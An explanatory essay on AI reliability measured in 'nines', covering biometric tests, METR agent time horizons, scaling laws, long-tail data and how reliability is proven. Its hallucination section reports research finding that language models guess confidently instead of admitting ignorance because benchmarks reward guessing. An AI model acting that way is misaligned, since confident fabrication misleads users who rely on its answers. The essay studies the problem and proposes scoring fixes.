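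When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests whether commercial face recognition software can tell if two photos show the same person, the usual threshold allows one false match per million comparisons of different people, which is six nines. At that threshold, the best algorithms miss very few genuine matches, and even a middling one does fairly well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's entry, which ranked 112th among more than 350 on border-crossing photos, missed 1.08%. The program therefore has six nines against false matches but only about two against misses. For unlocking a phone or guarding a door, avoiding false matches matters more, since a genuine user who is turned away can usually try again.

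Searching a large database for one person is harder, because every other person in it could be a false match. But fingerprint searches have reached three nines for both missed matches and false ones. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* describes a NIST test in which Idemia's software searched 1.6 million records using prints of the left and right index fingers. It missed 0.03% of the people who were in the database, or 3.5 nines, and wrongly returned a match in at most 0.1% of searches for people who were not. Fingerprint matching is older than modern neural networks, so this is better evidence of how reliable software can be on a narrow task than of what neural networks can do.

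A program's measured reliability depends on the test conditions. NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, a table of results from another fingerprint test, lists a program by Innovatrics that missed 0.019% of genuine matches (3.7 nines) with two fingers and a limit of one false match per 100 comparisons. With one finger and a limit of one per 10,000, it missed 0.284% (2.5 nines). A buyer who saw only the first result could easily expect too much of a scanner that reads a single finger.

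*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, lists conditions under which a face search will succeed "100% of the time". The algorithm must be a recent leading one, and the database must contain a photo of the person that is not too old. The image must not have been manipulated, and its lighting, sharpness, expression and other properties must fall within an acceptable range, which Grother calls the capture envelope. In the slides, the head may turn or nod by no more than five degrees. Grother adds that twins and partly covered faces can still cause trouble.

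Reliability falls quickly outside those conditions. Grother gives results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched 1.6 million border photos for people whose stored picture dated from their early teens. After ten years, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men, so its reliability was below 90% for both groups.

Reliability can also vary between groups of people photographed under the same conditions. Grother reports one algorithm's false-match rates for men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. About one in 24,000 comparisons produced a false match among Eastern European men, compared with about one in 1,550 among West African men. The algorithm thus has 4.4 nines of reliability against false matches for the Eastern European men and 3.2 for the West African men.

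## What happens to reliability over long tasks?

An agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will usually fail at a job with 100 steps. If one mistake ruins the job, its chance of success is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

With a success rate of $p$ per step, the number of steps at which the agent's chances fall to 50% is

$$N_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

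If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step therefore makes the task it can complete half the time about ten times longer.

These calculations assume that every step is equally risky, that failures are independent, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. In real jobs, failures often aren't independent. Suppose 1% of steps fail, but they all occur in one job in 100, for which the agent lacks the right password. Then 99% of jobs succeed, although the failure rate per step is the same as before.

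Repairing mistakes matters just as much as avoiding them. If an agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, its failure rate per step drops from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten would finish about 90% of 100-step jobs. Taking a vote among several attempts at each step can have a similar effect. Programming suits this kind of agent because a failed test reveals a mistake and the agent can undo its last change. Some mistakes in other work, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone.

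### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes can also make later steps riskier. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested language models on a long job that required no planning or outside knowledge. The models had to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn. A small gain per step can therefore let a model complete much longer jobs, even though it looks like slow progress on a benchmark of short questions.

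Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see, varying the number of errors in it. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. One plausible reason is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it has begun, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering largely avoided the problem.

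The tendency to make more mistakes after a first one is more damaging in jobs that allow repair, because the agent is most likely to err again just when it needs to recover. If a single mistake ruins the job, the agent's later behavior hardly matters. Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025, most of them much weaker than today's.

### How METR measures time horizons

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It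 then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50%. It measures difficulty by how long a person would take, not by how long the agent works, which is typically several times shorter.

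In early 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have done tasks that long.

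A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours may succeed consistently at some 27-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Does an agent's risk of failure stay constant?

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow the same law as radioactive decay. An agent would have a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work, if it had not failed yet, would never change. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would then be

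$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For the best model at the time, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% one, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

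This is the same calculation as for 100 steps, but with minutes instead of steps. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

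$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k}\right].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ stretches the whole curve, and $k$ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises if $k$ is larger and falls if $k$ is smaller. Hamilton found a $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6. At that value, an agent ten hours into a task is 40% as likely to fail in the next minute as it was after one hour. Newer models had a much longer $\lambda$ but about the same $k$. People had a $k$ of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

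METR's data can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because they record only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. A falling hazard can also appear if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant during each task, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict success at under 4% of ten-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds at 25%, nearly all of them easy.

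There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. If runs were independent and their outcomes depended only on task length, all of a model's runs on the same task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Much of what looks like bad luck on a long task is therefore a fixed weakness of the model on that task, like the blind spots Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions.

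### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

Many owners need far better than a 50% chance of success, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the scoring programs for two tasks in 100 reject correct work, even a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon.

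The alternative is to extend a fitted curve, and the answer then depends on which curve one picks. For the Weibull distribution, the horizon at success rate $q$ is

$$T_q = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last row uses METR's logistic curve, which statisticians call log-logistic because it is a logistic function of the logarithm of time. The curve's slope is 0.6, the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the models in METR's original study.

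| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Weibull ($k = 0.6$) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Log-logistic ($\beta = 0.6$) | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 33 seconds |

The curves agree to within a factor of about two at 80%, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99% and by more than 70 at 99.9%. Ord reports a wider gap between the last two curves, with the log-logistic 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull one. At that ratio, the log-logistic horizon would be 28 minutes here. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The $k$ and the slope also come from models much older than those with 27-hour horizons.

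Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Most of the 99% estimates fall in that range or just below it. Shortening a task from 30 minutes to two may therefore barely improve an agent's chances of success, and none of the three curves allows for that.

Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on LessWrong, accounts for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Its estimate is lower because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. People involved in METR's analysis replied that its curve already reflects this variation, since it is fitted to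 all the tasks of each length. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model that gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. This seems likely to explain part of the gap, because many of METR's human times are rough guesses.

The uncertainty also affects forecasts. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. If they all double every 3.6 months, an agent with a constant hazard gains a nine on tasks of a fixed length about once a year, compared with once every 20 months if $k$ is 0.6.

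### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

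AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's figures from November are more modest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

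*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times too high for 80% horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times too high for those inside Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives these horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

Those ratios probably overstate the gap. METR had not measured the 80% horizons used for comparison, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam also acknowledges that some requests from staff may be impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may do better.

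The gap is too large for these objections to explain fully, and other evidence also suggests that a gap exists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own use and found none of the designs good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

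OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length predicts success less well in real work than on METR's tasks. In those figures, the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, while in the table's curves it is three to seven times as long, so shortening a task helps less than the curves predict. The kind of work matters a great deal. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

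## Why does each further nine cost so much?

OpenAI's agents would have to gain more than two nines to pass 99.9% of those training-run checks instead of 79%. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work. He based this estimate on his five years at Tesla, during which the self-driving team got through "maybe three nines or two nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time.

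The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports two estimates in The Technium's *The March of Nines*. One matches Karpathy's, and the other is that each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. If the first nine costs $1 million, five nines cost $5 million at a constant price but $11 billion if the price rises tenfold each time. Neither Karpathy nor Kelly offers measurements. Researchers have measured how much more training data a network needs to make fewer mistakes, which is a closely related question.

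### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data or computing power grows. Over a wide range it usually follows a power law:

$$E = E_0 + cD^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $E$ is the failure rate, $D$ is the number of training examples and $c$ sets the height of the curve. The floor, $E_0$, is the error that remains however much data the network gets. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the error falls. If the floor is zero, one more nine takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is 100 times as much at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 2,150 times as much at $\alpha = 0.3$. Each further nine multiplies the data needed by the same factor, so two more nines at $\alpha = 0.3$ take about 4.6 million times as much.

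Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured such curves at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on a share of a dataset, roughly doubling the share each time, and searched for the best network size at each step. The work took about 50 years of processor time. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents, assuming no floor.

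| Task | What counts as a failure | $\alpha$ | Data needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos | The model's best guess is wrong | 0.309 | 1,700 times as much |
| Recognising objects in photos | The model's five best guesses are all wrong | 0.488 | 110 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | A character is wrong | 0.299 | 2,200 times as much |
| Translating German into English | A word or piece of a word is wrong | 0.128 | 65 million times as much |

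The two rows for photos describe the same networks and pictures. Allowing five guesses cuts the resources needed for the next nine by a factor of about 15, so that requirement depends on how failure is defined as well as on the task.

These increases in data go well beyond what Baidu's experiments covered. With fewer than about 25 photos of each kind of object, the networks did little better than guessing, and the largest training set had 800 of each. The power law therefore held over a 32-fold increase in data, enough to gain less than half a nine.

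Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope. Some recent work also suggests that the slope depends mainly on the problem. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) compares nine methods on large tables of data, and on most datasets a single exponent fits all the methods almost as well as separate ones. The exponent is 0.16 to 0.18 for predicting cooking times, road routes and weather, and 0.34 for data from the trading firm Jane Street. For delivery times it is 0.0055, so extra data hardly helps. (These curves show the typical size of an error, or how well a model ranks cases, so they don't translate directly into nines.) *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts a language model's exponent from statistics of the text alone.

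The power law has exceptions. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), the exponent varied with the number of layers, and the law no longer held beyond about 29,000 examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem. That seems like the right advice for anyone who wants to extend a curve by several nines.

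Computation must grow even faster than the data, because a larger dataset needs a larger network to make use of it. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data. If both must grow 100-fold, the computation grows 10,000-fold. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the best way to divide a given amount of computation between network size and data. For language models, where the exponents for size and data are both about 0.34, the exponent for computation comes to 0.17.

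### Rare cases

A power law is what one would expect if most of the remaining errors come from rare cases. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, shows this with about the simplest learner possible, a program that memorises. It gives the right answer to any kind of case it has seen before and fails on every kind it hasn't. If kind $k$ turns up with probability $p_k$, the failure rate after $D$ examples is

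$$E(D) = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^D,$$

because $(1-p_k)^D$ is the chance that kind $k$ has not yet appeared.

The shape of the curve now depends on how common each kind is. Frequencies in real data, such as those of words in a text, often follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is proportional to some power of its rank. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds, and the frequency of the $k$th most common is proportional to $1/k^2$. The most common kind then makes up 61% of cases, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%, and the failure rate is about $0.69/\sqrt{D}$.

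| Training examples | Kinds seen at least once | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 6.9% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.069% | 3.2 |

To gain a nine, the learner has to be trained on ten times as many kinds of case. That takes 100 times as many examples because nearly all of them repeat kinds already covered. Between 10,000 examples and a million, only about one new example in 800 is of a new kind. With a longer tail, error falls more slowly as examples are added. If the frequency of the $k$th most common kind is proportional to $k^{-1.43}$ instead of $k^{-2}$, the exponent relating error to the number of examples drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

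Without the long tail, the tenth nine would take no more examples than the second. If there were only 1,000 kinds of case, all equally common, the failure rate after $D$ examples would be about $e^{-D/1000}$, so every 2,300 examples would add a nine.

Real datasets seem to have long tails, even within a single category. Pictures of birds show many species, from different angles and against different backgrounds, and some combinations appear only once. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a network has to memorise these examples to be as accurate as possible, because it can't tell from a single example whether it is an outlier that won't recur or a rare kind that will. Feldman gives the example of 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the $k$th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the examples are then the only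 one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner.

Training methods that protect privacy offer a rough test of how much accuracy depends on memorised examples, since they prevent a network from memorising any one person's data. In results that Feldman cites, these methods reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. The methods also add noise to training, so the loss of memorised examples may not explain the whole drop.

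Driving appears to have an especially long tail. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and found that the training error fell as a power law in the amount of computation. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it could train on far more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because a model needs more examples to learn the less common ways of driving.

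Unlike Hutter's learner, a neural network can generalise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine rare things they have memorised, so one that knows an unusual vehicle and an unusual road layout may handle the two together. The curve can also have a different shape if the data follow hidden rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a case in which the error stays high until there are enough examples to infer the rules, then drops steeply. Novikov shows that the same power law can arise because training corrects some kinds of error faster than others, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't prove that rare cases are the cause.

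### Errors that more data can't remove

The floor, $E_0$, comes partly from ambiguous inputs. Suppose 1% of the digits on scanned forms are so smudged that they are equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. Even the best possible reader would get about half of those wrong, so the failure rate can't fall below 0.5%, which is 2.3 nines of reliability. Training on more smudged forms would not lower this floor, but a better scanner might.

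The floor slows improvement well before the failure rate reaches it. If a network fails on 1.5% of these forms and the floor is 0.5%, one percentage point of its error is avoidable. Removing nine tenths of that takes as much extra data as a full nine would take without a floor, but the failure rate falls only to 0.6%, a gain of 0.4 nines. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had not yet reached the floor on any real task. Wrong labels in the training data or the test set can also create a floor.

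A poor design also limits how low the error rate can go. Language models in the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. If a sentence begins with "She lost it" and gets as far as "out of", such a model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

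Ordinary training also does little for rare cases because it minimises the average error. Suppose one kind of case makes up 90% of a model's work and the model fails on 0.2% of them, while another kind makes up 0.01% and the model fails on all of them. Halving the failures on the common kind lowers the average error nine times as much as eliminating the failures on the rare kind. Prioritising the common kind is reasonable at one or two nines, but at four nines the rare kind alone would use up the whole allowance for error.

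Novikov works this out exactly for a memorising learner that will face four situations, with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With only five training examples, leaving out the rarest situation gives the best average performance. With ten, the rarest situation should make up about 14% of the training mix, nearly three times its share in use. A data mix that was right for reaching the first nine can therefore be wrong for reaching the next.

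### Facts that appear only once

The long tail also helps explain hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

No rule connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model has to learn each birthday from its training text. Einstein's appears there many times, but an obscure person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one trained only to predict text, will get a certain share of such arbitrary facts wrong even if everything in its training text is true.

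The proof starts from an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any model that generates answers can also judge them, by accepting the ones to which it assigns a high enough probability. If it judges badly, it must also generate badly, and its rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. For arbitrary facts this leads to a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

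$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. Each question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays). The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. It tends to be small in base models because their training rewards a close match. If 20% of a billion birthday facts appear only once and $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

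The share of facts seen only once estimates how often the next fact will be one the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. In the Zipf example above, about 0.69% of the 10,000 examples are the only one of their kind, and the learner's failure rate is also about 0.69%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucinations rose with the share of facts seen only once, as predicted. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text.

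The bound doesn't cover facts that follow a pattern, or ones that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries. It also applies only to base models, which developers train further before release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Whether declining makes a product more reliable depends on how many questions it can leave unanswered and still be useful.

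Kalai and colleagues argue that released models still guess because of how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even guessing a birthday at random has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, and developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than $t$ confident. The deduction is 9 points for a target of 90% and would be 999 points for 99.9%.

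Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025 and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model declines if two attempts at an answer disagree. It reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This supports the claim that current scoring discourages caution. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from scoring, because the researchers didn't train any models under different scoring rules.

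### The same work or ten times the work?

Kevin Kelly's tenfold estimate looks optimistic, based on learning curves, for a developer who only adds more data of the same kind. Gaining each nine with ten times the data requires a learning-curve exponent of 1. That is roughly the best possible exponent in Hutter's model when the kinds of case are unlimited, and the exponents measured at Baidu are all below 0.5.

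Karpathy's experience can still be accurate, because equal time per nine is compatible with a power law. If the data grow by a factor of $g$ each year and the floor is zero, then

$$\text{nines gained per year} = \alpha \log_{10} g,$$

which stays the same from year to year. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten times as much data every year, a developer gains a nine every two years. Two or three nines in five years would require the data to grow 6- to 16-fold a year at that exponent, or 22- to 100-fold at $\alpha = 0.3$. The engineers might work the same hours throughout while the number of cars, recordings and processors multiplied. The price of a nine would then be constant in years of an engineer's work and rise steeply in everything else. The arrangement lasts only as long as the inputs can keep multiplying.

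Engineers also do more than add data. Kevin Kelly argues that each further nine takes a new method rather than more of the same, such as another level of redundancy or a different way of monitoring. A new method may lower the whole curve or its floor, so the cost of the next nine doesn't have to follow the old curve.

Kevin Kelly's forecast for Waymo falls between the two estimates. He says the company has spent about $25 billion and will need another $25 billion and at least a decade before one person can oversee 100,000 cars. Assuming the first $25 billion bought five nines, the sixth would cost $5 billion if every nine cost the same, about $25 billion if each cost twice as much as the last, and $225 billion if each cost ten times as much. This is a guess about one company, but the cost of each nine could grow at many rates between staying constant and rising tenfold.

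### Cheaper nines

Developers can do better than these curves if they choose their training examples well. In the Zipf example, 10,000 random examples leave a failure rate of 0.69%. A developer who could instead pick one example of each of the 10,000 most common kinds would reduce it to 0.006%. The next nine would then take ten times as much data instead of 100 times as much.

The gain is even larger when the number of situations is limited. In Novikov's case of four situations, 50 examples drawn at the situations' natural frequencies leave a failure rate of about 0.4%. Novikov's formula gives a rate of less than one in a million for the best choice of 50. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares for every situation, however rare some are in use.

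Sometimes a well-chosen example can remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. An engineer looking for the temperature at which a part fails can keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Each test halves the range, so three or four tests make the estimate ten times as precise, and the next tenfold gain takes another three or four. Hestness and colleagues suggested filtering the training data as one way to improve on the power law, and Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that discarding the less useful examples could do so.

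Choosing the right examples is difficult because a developer has to recognise a rare case among millions of ordinary ones before anyone can label it or collect more like it. Developers also can't select a case that has never occurred, and Kevin Kelly notes that beyond five nines, designers are preparing for events nobody has seen.

A model that has already learned a great deal about the world may need fewer examples of rare cases. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense. Newer models already have both, Patel argued, so using them in a new line of work might be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy was unsure how much of this ability comes without further work, and replied that language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

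Reasoning has produced some of the largest jumps in reliability. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), spells the word out one letter at a time and reliably finds the single D. The two models probably had similar training text, so more examples are unlikely to explain the difference.

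More reasoning also improved Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability by about 1.25 nines on the mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but hardly helped on the picture questions. At an exponent of 0.3, the same 1.25-nine gain would take about 15,000 times as much training data.

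## How can anyone tell that a system has three nines?

A developer who has paid for a third nine still has to show that the system has it. The most direct evidence is a long test without a single failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which such a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

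$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000.

A system with exactly three nines has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, while one with four nines has a 74% chance. A developer can allow for a few failures by running a longer test. With one failure in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$, so 4,700 trials with one failure give the same bound as 3,000 with none.

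Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than putting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes ten million runs.

The rule also depends on assumptions that are easy to break. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that such a calculation is valid only if the trials match the mix of cases in use, the outcomes are independent, the judging is accurate, and nobody changes the system in the meantime. Putting 100 questions to a model 30 times each does not amount to 3,000 independent trials, because a model's attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Outcomes can also be related when conversations come from the same customer or draw on the same retrieved document.

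In Zhao's example of a claim precise enough to test, a company accepts a customer-service model only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, provided they resemble the disputes that the company's customers bring.

### Why testing can't reach the highest levels

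Testing for rare disasters takes an impractical number of trials. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the number for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Developers would replace the software many times in that period, so most of the miles would test versions no longer in use.

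Aircraft software has an even stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that software meets it would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, which is 342,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 of them. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish reliability this high. They also rejected two alternatives. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen while programmers remove faults, still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side helps only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

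Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another $x$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the engineer should therefore give the system only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Different starting beliefs give different answers, but an engineer can be far more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test.

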